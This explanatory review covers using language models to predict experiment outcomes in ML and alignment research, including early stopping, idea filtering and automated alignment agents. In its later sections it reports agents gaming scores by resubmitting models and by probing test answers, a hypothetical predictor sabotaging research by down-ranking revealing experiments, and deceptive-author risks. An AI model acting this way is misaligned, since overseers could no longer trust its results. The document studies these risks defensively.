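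The formula also measures gains relative to the average idea, which may be worse than making no change. If the average idea lowers the score by 0.5 standard deviations, the best of ten improves it by 1.04 and Opus 5.5's pick by 0.58, or 56% as much. The bell curve is also a simplification, because Bansal and colleagues found that most ideas barely changed the score. Much of a predictor's value may therefore come from spotting a rare large gain, such as the extra column in the pizza task.

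### When predictions decided what to run

Foster and colleagues tested an AI agent that proposes and runs machine-learning experiments, with and without a predictor that decides which candidate programs to execute. With the predictor, the agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, a 4% gain. A second version, which could also run small pilot experiments before deciding, reached 0.729, a 7% gain. Both versions took about 15 hours to match the unguided agent's 24-hour result, and this time saving is a larger benefit than the improvement in scores.

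A predictor can also learn from earlier experiments. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. The experiments took almost 172,000 hours on H100 processors. Each record describes a starting recipe, a change to it and the measured gain. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 some of these records and asked it to predict the gains from other changes.

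In one test, the model chose three of 16 candidate changes. Wang and colleagues measured regret, the gain from the best candidate minus the gain from the best of the three chosen. The table gives the average across five language-model recipes, in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Basis for choosing three of 16 | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0111 |
| Linear (ridge) regression on records from other recipes | 0.0049 |
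| Most similar changes in records from other recipes | 0.0046 |
| Opus 5 without records | 0.0025 |
| Opus 5 with records from other recipes | 0.0012 |

Without any records, Opus 5 removed 77% of the regret left by choosing at random. Giving it records from other recipes halved the remaining regret. This further improvement is real on average but small. A researcher would probably not notice it in a single project, because retraining an unchanged recipe with a different random seed typically changes its score by 0.003 to 0.006.

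Opus 5 did better than the two statistical methods partly because it could read the recipe it was predicting for. One candidate change was to use a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, in a recipe that already used Muon. The method based on similar changes predicted a gain of 0.018 because those changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The change made the score 0.036 worse, and Opus 5 had predicted that it would be 0.035 worse without seeing any records.

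Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer project using experiments they had already run. In each of eight rounds, Opus 5 received 16 new candidates, chose three, and learned their results. When it started with 244 earlier records from the same recipe, its best result was 15.8% better on average than when it started with none. With 244 records from other recipes, it was 11.6% better. Both percentages compare Opus 5 with itself, so they show how much the records helped, not how much better the model did than unguided choice. They are averages over only five simulated projects, all drawn from one pool of 231 candidates.

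The budget of 24 runs also leaves out the computing time needed to produce the records. Based on the average experiment on that recipe, 244 records took about 4,400 processor-hours, roughly ten times as much as the 24 runs. A laboratory that has kept its old results gets this benefit with almost no extra computing, but it would rarely be worth running hundreds of experiments just to train a predictor. Scoring 16 candidates with the predictor cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment.

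Past records improved the rankings much more than extra reasoning did. On one recipe, raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding records at the lowest setting increased the correlation to 0.89. Records helped all 13 models tested, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest one without them.

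### Stopping a run early

A laboratory can also save money by stopping an experiment after it has started. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the first fifth of the progress curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. This is easier than predicting the outcome before the experiment starts, because the forecaster has already seen some results.

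Zhao and colleagues score forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect. On the smooth curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of the best program that extends the curve. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-extending program. An expensive language model therefore adds the most when the early part of a curve is least useful for predicting its final value.

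In a small but stricter test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first fifth of training, so the early training curves held no evidence of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this way. Picking the run that was ahead early in training was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

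Zhao and colleagues also replayed ten existing groups of pretraining runs, 85 runs in all. The replay trained every run in a group for a fifth of its budget, then finished only the most promising. If a group has *n* runs and the laboratory finishes *m* of them, the share of the full training budget it spends is

0.2 + 0.8 × *m*/*n*.

Finishing one run out of ten uses 28% of the full training budget. When GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were used to pick the runs, finishing one per group was enough to get, on average, within 1% of the group's range from the best final loss. Picking the runs with the best loss so far matched this only when a quarter of the runs were finished in one collection and half in the other. Compared with that method, using the forecasts took 33.5% less training budget in the first collection and 42.6% less in the second.

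These results are encouraging, but they come from ten groups of runs and did not extend to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where the forecasts were no better than keeping whichever runs were ahead. More accurate forecasters also did not reliably save more of the budget. Across the language models, the correlation between forecasting skill and budget saved was only 0.23. One reason is that a forecaster can be wrong by the same amount about every run in a group, which lowers its score but does not change how it ranks the runs.

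The models were also poor at spotting runs that were about to fail. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. One warning rule did better, but they excluded it because it used the same measurement they had used to label many of the failures. If 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, a monitor with these error rates would stop about 4 of them along with 18 healthy runs. A laboratory could use such warnings to decide which runs a person should inspect, but shouldn't use them to stop runs automatically.

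### Predicting experiments and designing them

In these tests, someone else supplied the candidates. A research agent also has to propose experiments, and it may not be good at judging its own. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent NLP papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. For each paper, each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team, proposing five experiments each time. Before any experiments were run, the model ranked its five proposals and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold the model had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three models judged their value.

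The agent's top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. The ranking's advantage over running whichever experiment the agent wrote first was only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so the result is not clear evidence of useful judgment. Agents ranked the experiment they wrote first at the top in 47% of cases.

The agents' probabilities were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, and a forecast based only on how often experiments passed scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agents. The agents' reading and literature searches did not measurably improve their forecasts.

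The study is weaker evidence about real research budgets, because the agents knew that every experiment would run and had little reason to rank carefully. Models also made all the judgments of value, after seeing the results. So the study does not show that rankings are useless, but it gives a laboratory no good reason to rank proposals instead of taking the first one.

Models do considerably better when they can learn from one experiment before designing the next, as they can in *TasteVal*. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt at one of the eight unpublished tasks gets 40 hours on a single processor. *TasteVal* compares models with 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget after several paid hours of reading. At least two experts attempted each task,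 and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

The compute multiplier is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Opus 5.5 had the highest, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So it would reach the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours, or plausibly 9 to 35. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

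This lead did not come from highly original ideas. A model classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and labeled none as having a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known techniques, as did 72% of the human submissions. The experts were also more careful to account for chance. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

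It also didn't depend on accurate predictions. When models predicted the scores of individual experiments from the same project, they closed only about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the unavoidable error. A researcher who predicts imperfectly can still make fast progress by choosing informative experiments and learning from the results. Conversely, a model that ranks other people's proposals well, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, may not be able to design good experiments.

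A reliable score may matter more. On four tasks, *TasteVal* tested models that could not see how their work would be scored, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is a reason for caution in fields such as AI safety, where the available scores are often only proxies.

### Losing the surprising results

Scientists who use a model's predictions to choose experiments may skip the ones that would reveal errors in the papers it learned from. Luo and colleagues worry that scientists will drop a study because a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. They write that this would sometimes be sensible, but that sometimes the literature behind the prediction has a gap or an error, and running the study could lead to a breakthrough. They add that a result the model predicted confidently may look like only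 a small advance.

Whether a filter finds more or fewer breakthroughs depends on how often it passes them. The filter in the opening example passes 28% of all ideas. If a laboratory has plenty of ideas and a fixed number of runs, the filter finds more of any kind of idea that it passes more than 28% of the time, and fewer of any kind that it passes less often:

| How the filter treats breakthrough ideas | Share passed | Breakthroughs per run, compared with no filter |
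|---|---|---|
| Like other working ideas | 77% | 2.7 times as many |
| Like failing ideas | 23% | 0.8 times as many |
| Worse than failing ideas | 10% | 0.35 times as many |

The objection is therefore serious only if the model rates breakthroughs about as low as ideas that fail. That is quite possible for a result that contradicts most of the model's training data. If the laboratory has few ideas and could test them all, every breakthrough the filter rejects is simply a loss.

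Some evidence suggests that models lean towards safe choices. In Kanke's study, the experiments that agents ranked first passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those they ranked last. When models ranked proposals they had not necessarily written, their top choices were less likely than a random pick to be non-obvious ideas that went beyond the paper. The agents' own top choices showed no such bias. These results do not measure breakthroughs, but researchers could use the BrainBench data for a first check, by testing whether the abstracts that most models got wrong later attracted more citations than the rest.

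A laboratory that wants to learn something, and not just raise a score, has a further reason not to pick the likeliest successes. If an experiment has probability *p* of working, the average information from running it, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An experiment that can either succeed or fail has an expected information gain of 1 bit if its predicted chance of success is 50%, but only 0.29 bits if that chance is 95%. Favouring experiments that are almost certain to succeed therefore means choosing ones that teach researchers very little.

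The simplest remedy is to run a random share of the rejected ideas. In the opening example, the filter rejects 716 ideas, of which 23 (3.2%) would have worked. Suppose the laboratory has 100 runs and uses ten of them on random rejects. It can expect about 24.7 successes instead of 27.1, a loss of 9%. In return, it can estimate how many good ideas the filter discards, and it gets results for rejected ideas. Without those results, a predictor continually trained on the laboratory's data would learn only from ideas it had already selected. Ten such runs have only a 28% chance of including even one success, so a useful estimate requires many more.

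A laboratory could test a doubtful idea with a small pilot experiment instead of rejecting it outright. It could also reserve some experiments for ideas where the model's prediction differs from a specialist's, since people and models tend to make different mistakes.

A laboratory could also rank ideas by their chance of a large gain instead of their average gain. Suppose a model predicts a gain of 0.5 for one idea, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a gain of 0.2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first idea has almost no chance of a gain above 1, while the second has a chance of about 21%. This method works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, which few of these studies have checked.

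Kanke proposes a test that could show which approach works best. An agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments and could change its plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, which would finally allow a comparison with people. Requiring some agents to spend a tenth of their budget on experiments they had ranked low would show how much agents lose by relying on their own rankings.

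## Applying the predictions to alignment research

Much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, consists of measuring a particular failure and trying to make it rarer. For example, a model may agree with a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A predictor could help alignment researchers decide:

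- which of two methods to run, such as two defences against jailbreaking
- whether an effect is likely to appear at all, such as whether training a model to answer consistently also strengthens its bad habits
- which question to study, such as whether to work on deception or sycophancy

Most of the evidence on outcome prediction concerns choices between methods. Wen and colleagues removed papers about "understanding" or "rethinking" a topic, in which researchers often test whether an effect exists. BrainBench does cover effects, but only in neuroscience and mostly their direction.

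### Direct evidence

Alignment was one of five topics in the expert comparison by Wen and colleagues, and accounted for between 6 and 12 of the 45 pairs. They don't report a separate score for each topic, and a score on so few pairs would be very imprecise. For example, if their system had picked the winner in six of nine alignment pairs, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from 35% to 88%.

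The full set of 1,585 test pairs may contain many more alignment experiments. If one pair in twenty concerned alignment, there would be about 80 such pairs, enough to estimate an accuracy near 77% to within about 9 points. Anyone with the data could sort the pairs by topic, which would be the easiest way to improve the evidence.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and ten AI models both predicted the results of six AI-safety experiments poorly. The researchers got 39.8% of their answers fully correct, and the models got between 34% and 47%.

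Two projects that used AI agents as alignment researchers give indirect evidence about how well people predict research results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents study how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training data. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method is scored by the share of the performance gap it closes, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and succeeded in many directions that the human researchers had expected to fail.

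The team would have missed those successes if it had run only what it expected to work. But the team doesn't say how many of its expectations were wrong, so this anecdote doesn't measure how accurate human predictions are.

The other project asked people for ideas and then tested them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures under study. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For every benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

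share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying the *k* shares together and taking the *k*th root. Shares of 60%, 50% and 40% give an overall score of 49%, but if any share is zero, the overall score is zero. A method also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

The ideas addressed seven failures, and on three of them no human idea scored above zero. The researchers presumably expected their ideas to work, so experienced people are sometimes badly wrong about alignment methods. But the standard was strict, because an idea had to improve every benchmark to get any credit.

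### Why skill in machine learning might carry over

Many alignment experiments are ordinary machine-learning experiments whose outcome is a safety score. Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose and test 1,601 methods for reducing alignment failures, and most relied on familiar techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model that has learned from thousands of papers how such techniques behave could predict their effect on a safety benchmark.

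Accuracy in one area is only weak evidence of accuracy in another. Bansal and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between Kaggle tasks, and Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned models did much worse outside language processing.

The similarity of the agents' methods also makes prediction harder. When nearly every candidate uses the same basic technique, a predictor has to choose between close variants, such as two ways of selecting training examples. Random variation in training can reverse the result more easily than it could between very different methods.

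### Few past results to learn from

GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy on published pairs only after training on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes, and alignment is a younger field with fewer published comparisons. Published papers mostly report successes, so a predictor trained on them may also overestimate how often methods work and effects appear.

A predictor may not need thousands of examples. Wang and colleagues improved a model's rankings by giving it a few hundred records of past experiments to read. Records from other training recipes also helped.

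Automated research could also supply many of the missing results. Before each run, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues write a short paper describing the method, its motivation, the training data and the settings. The system freezes this paper before the agent sees a result, then attaches the score. The paper and score together give a description free of hindsight and an outcome, which is almost exactly what a predictor needs to learn from. Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that their agents' logs keep every failed idea, and suggest using the logs to train future agents.

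The agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure, which could form about 11,000 pairs (150 × 149 / 2). These pairs would contain far less information than the same number of unrelated comparisons, because each method would appear in about 149 of them and many methods are small variations on one another.

A shortage of past results is a serious problem mainly for slow experiments. A laboratory can produce hundreds of examples in a few days if each run takes half an hour. If a run takes a month, it would have to rely on records of other experiments, and nobody has shown how well those would work for predicting alignment results.

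### Unsettled metrics

An accurate prediction of a benchmark score is useful only if the score measures something researchers care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such measures are especially hard to find in alignment. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately given a flaw, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Deciding what these results imply about a deployed system takes judgment, and experts may disagree.

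A calculation shows how much a weak proxy can cost. Suppose predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with benchmark results, about what Claude Opus 5.5 achieved on Kaggle experiments. Suppose the benchmark has a correlation of 0.3 with the real aim, such as honest behaviour after deployment. The 0.3 is invented, because nobody knows the true value. If nothing else links the predictions to the real aim, their correlation with it is

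0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

If prediction, benchmark and real aim follow a joint bell curve, the correlation determines how often a laboratory would choose the better of two methods, and how much it would gain by picking one method from ten. The last column gives this gain in standard deviations above a random pick:

| Basis for choosing | Correlation with the real aim | Picks the better of two | Gain from ten methods |
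|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the benchmark result | 0.21 | 57% | 0.32 |
| Running the benchmark on every method | 0.30 | 60% | 0.46 |
| Predicting the result on a better benchmark (0.6) | 0.42 | 64% | 0.65 |

The predictor would choose the better of two methods 75% of the time as measured by the benchmark, but only 57% of the time as measured by the real aim. Most of this loss comes from the benchmark's weak correlation with the real aim. A perfect predictor would raise the correlation between the predictions and the real aim only from 0.21 to 0.30. Doubling the benchmark's correlation with the real aim would raise it to 0.42 with the same predictor.

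Averaging several benchmarks is one way to get a stronger link to the real aim. If four benchmarks each correlate at 0.3 with the real aim and at 0.3 with one another, their average correlates at about 0.44 with the real aim. Predictions that correlate at 0.7 with that average would correlate at 0.30 with the real aim.

The simple multiplication assumes that the predictions are related to the real aim only through the benchmark. If *s* is the partial correlation between prediction and aim, meaning the correlation that remains after accounting for the benchmark, the full formula gives

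0.7 × 0.3 + *s* × √( (1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.3²) ) = 0.21 + 0.68*s*.

*s* would be positive if the predictor recognised features that make a method effective but that the benchmark misses. With *s* = 0.2, the correlation would be 0.35, and the prediction would be a better guide to the real aim than the benchmark. *s* would be negative if the predictor favoured methods that raise the score by exploiting flaws in the benchmark. With *s* = −0.2, the correlation would fall to 0.07.

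Chen and colleagues' results suggest that alignment benchmarks are at least somewhat related to one another. For each of the ten failures, the method that scored highest on the agents' three to five benchmarks also improved the model on another benchmark the agents never saw. Scores also tended to improve together on Petri, a tool in which an AI system plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

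A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean better behaviour in conversation. In two extra runs, the agents could use only ideas that a language model rated as new enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in the Petri conversations one did much better on power seeking and the other did worse on sycophancy. Petri is also a proxy, so these comparisons can't show how well benchmark scores correlate with behaviour after deployment.

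Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a good honesty test or predict how models will behave once deployed. The training might teach the model a lot about what drives such behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn about whatever they measure instead, and nobody could detect the problem without a better test.

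### Findings that may not hold for stronger models

Alignment researchers want methods that will work on future systems, but they can only experiment on current ones, and small models are much cheaper to train. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents worked on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The best methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a less encouraging result at a larger scale. One of their best ideas had closed 78% of the performance gap on a small model, but when they adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so a better adaptation might have worked.

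A predictor that learns from small models could make this problem worse. In the same project, reinforcement learning methods mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones. A predictor that learned from those failures might rank similar methods low for a large model, and the laboratory would never find out whether they work. Including the model's size in every record and running some of the low-ranked methods on large models would reduce this risk.

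In an early experiment with a much stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The experiment shows that automated searches aren't limited to tiny models, though the score covers only the ten failures in the study.

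None of this evidence shows what will work on systems more capable than people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions, which makes their failures easier to catch. A more capable system might hide its failures, and even a predictor that had learned from every past experiment could have no examples of this.

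### Choosing what to study

Judging which question deserves attention is much harder than predicting a score. Bowkis and colleagues describe choosing research directions as a task on which human judgment is often systematically wrong. They cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, but a mistake in alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

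There is also no clear answer to train a predictor on. A study may look unimportant for years and then turn out to be essential, and nobody learns what would have happened if the researchers had chosen another question.

Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower task that does have known answers. A model would read about one generation of AI systems and predict which new failures will appear in the next. Researchers could train it on past generations, where they already know which failures came next, and use its predictions to decide which tests to build first. The model would still miss failures that nobody had noticed or measured in those generations.

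### Trusting the predictor

Even an accurate predictor may be unsafe to rely on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) discusses a predictor that forecasts what a camera in a vault will show. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell whether a diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will take it and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. Similarly, a correct prediction that a model will pass an honesty test doesn't show whether the model is honest or has learned to recognise the test.

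Their main worry is about asking a language model to write alignment research. They treat the model as a predictor of text that could appear in its training data. A researcher might give it the title of a paper that solves alignment and have it predict the rest. The danger arises in several steps:

1. As AI systems improve, they write more of the text on the internet.
2. The better a piece of work is, the more likely it is that an AI system wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer.
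3. Some future AI systems might be deceptive and publish alignment research designed to mislead people.
4. A predictor asked for an extraordinary solution might conclude that such a system is its likeliest source, and produce what that system would write.

Suppose the predictor treats one research paper in 1,000 as the work of a deceptive AI, and a paper by such an AI as 5,000 times more likely than a paper by a person to contain an apparent full solution to alignment. The odds that a deceptive AI wrote a paper with such a solution are then about 5 to 1, or 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show how asking for an impressive result can make an otherwise unlikely author the most plausible one. The predictor's imitation of that author can be harmful even if the predictor isn't superhuman and has never seen text from a deceptive AI.

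Hubinger and colleagues reply that researchers could ask for predictions of human work in a world without advanced AI. Researchers could also make the request more specific, for example by training the model on text labelled with reliable dates and web sources and then asking for text from a trusted source. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because predicting text is a simple goal, training may be more likely to produce a model that pursues it than one that only pretends to. They suggest inspecting the model's internal workings to check. They conclude that careful use of predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models.

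These replies have limits. A sudden solution to alignment is very unlikely in a world without advanced AI, so the model might still assign significant probability to a hidden AI author. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether their account applies to models trained with human feedback, and developers now train their leading models extensively after the text-prediction stage.

Asking a model to predict an experiment's outcome carries much less of this danger than asking it to write a solution. Any competent researcher might say "Method A will score higher," so making that prediction is unlikely to lead the model to imitate a deceptive AI. The answer also leaves very little room for manipulation, and the laboratory can check it by running both methods.

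The remaining danger is that a predictor with its own aims could steer research by repeatedly giving low ranks to experiments that would expose its faults. Running a random sample of the rejected experiments would help detect this. If the predictor had wrongly rejected 20 important experiments, a laboratory that ran a random 5% of all rejected experiments would have a 64% chance of running at least one of the 20. But a single wrong rejection would look like an ordinary error. The laboratory would have to compare the predictor's accuracy across topics and investigate if, for example, it was usually 75% accurate but only 55% accurate on experiments that test for deception.

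### Running many ideas instead

When experiments are cheap, a laboratory can run hundreds of ideas and may have little need to predict their results. Chen and colleagues tested this approach on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, social bias and hallucination. Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for methods in parallel, and each repeated the same steps:

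1. It reads the survey and the results so far, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It describes its first choice in a short paper and writes the code.
3. A monitor checks that the method doesn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with all five agents.

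The agents searched for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving. On all seven failures for which people had supplied ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't equal. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every run. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, so some of it is luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best one would appear about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain a 65-point lead on deception, but it could matter where the lead was small.

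The agents sometimes tried to exploit luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. In the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked out correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. A large search therefore needs a test that the agents can't access.

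Agents that run many ideas still need prediction, because each agent ranks its candidates before choosing one. The process is effective because the agent can correct a poor prediction half an hour later. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that fixing a large set of specific ideas in advance led to much worse results than giving agents a vague direction and letting them adapt. Many ideas that sounded convincing didn't work, and agents committed to them couldn't change course after early signs of failure.

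The effect of the starting direction is less clear. Wen, Qiu and colleagues got better results when they gave each agent a different direction. Chen and colleagues found similar performance in 30 runs that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In both projects, people had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks, so neither shows that agents can decide what is worth studying.

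The case for prediction becomes stronger as experiments get longer. On five processors, 150 runs take 15 hours if each lasts half an hour, but would take 90 days if each lasted three days. Chen and colleagues see large-scale testing and outcome prediction as complementary. They expect some failures to appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, and they call for predictors that could pick the most promising ideas for such experiments. Two of the three researchers, Chen and Wen, had also worked on the original study of machine-learning pairs.

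### A test that would settle more

Researchers could now test outcome prediction on new alignment experiments. The agents' short papers would make good questions because the agents write them before running the method. The predictor and the human experts would register their answers, with probabilities, before the runs start. The organisers would then run every method several times and keep every result, including those where neither method helped or the difference was too small to matter.

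The experts should get the same papers and solved examples as the model, a bonus for accuracy, and questions about failures they know well.

Each pair of methods that a predictor compares should come from a single stage of a search. Chen and colleagues found that methods became both more complex and more successful as a search went on, so a predictor given methods from different stages could do well by always choosing the more complex one, without judging whether the complexity helps. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and success weakened or reversed.

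A test also needs enough pairs. To distinguish an accuracy of 60% from guessing at 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the number of pairs is

*n* = ( 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4) )² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

If the pairs share no methods, there are 388 methods to test. Running each one three times, for half an hour per run, would take about 580 processor-hours. Getting one expert answer per pair would cost about $4,400, at nine minutes per answer and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

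Showing that the model beats the experts takes more pairs than showing that it beats guessing. If the model is right 60% of the time, the experts are right 50% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the test needs about 390 pairs. The existing comparison has 45.

These calculations also assume that every pair is independent, but a predictor that understands sycophancy will probably do well on most sycophancy pairs. If the test of 60% against 50% covers ten failures, and the correlation between answers on the same failure is only 0.02, the number of pairs needed rises from 194 to about 310. At a correlation of 0.05, it rises to more than 6,000. Covering 20 failures instead of ten would reduce that 6,000 to about 360, so it is better to include many failures than to collect hundreds of pairs on each.

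The organisers could ask for predictions of more than the main benchmark score. If they also measured each method on a hidden benchmark, in open-ended conversations and on a larger model, they would learn how quickly prediction accuracy falls as the outcome gets closer to what researchers care about. Some of the pairs should come from experiments that take days. Half-hour experiments make the test practical, but a laboratory can usually run those instead of predicting their results, so accuracy on longer experiments matters more.
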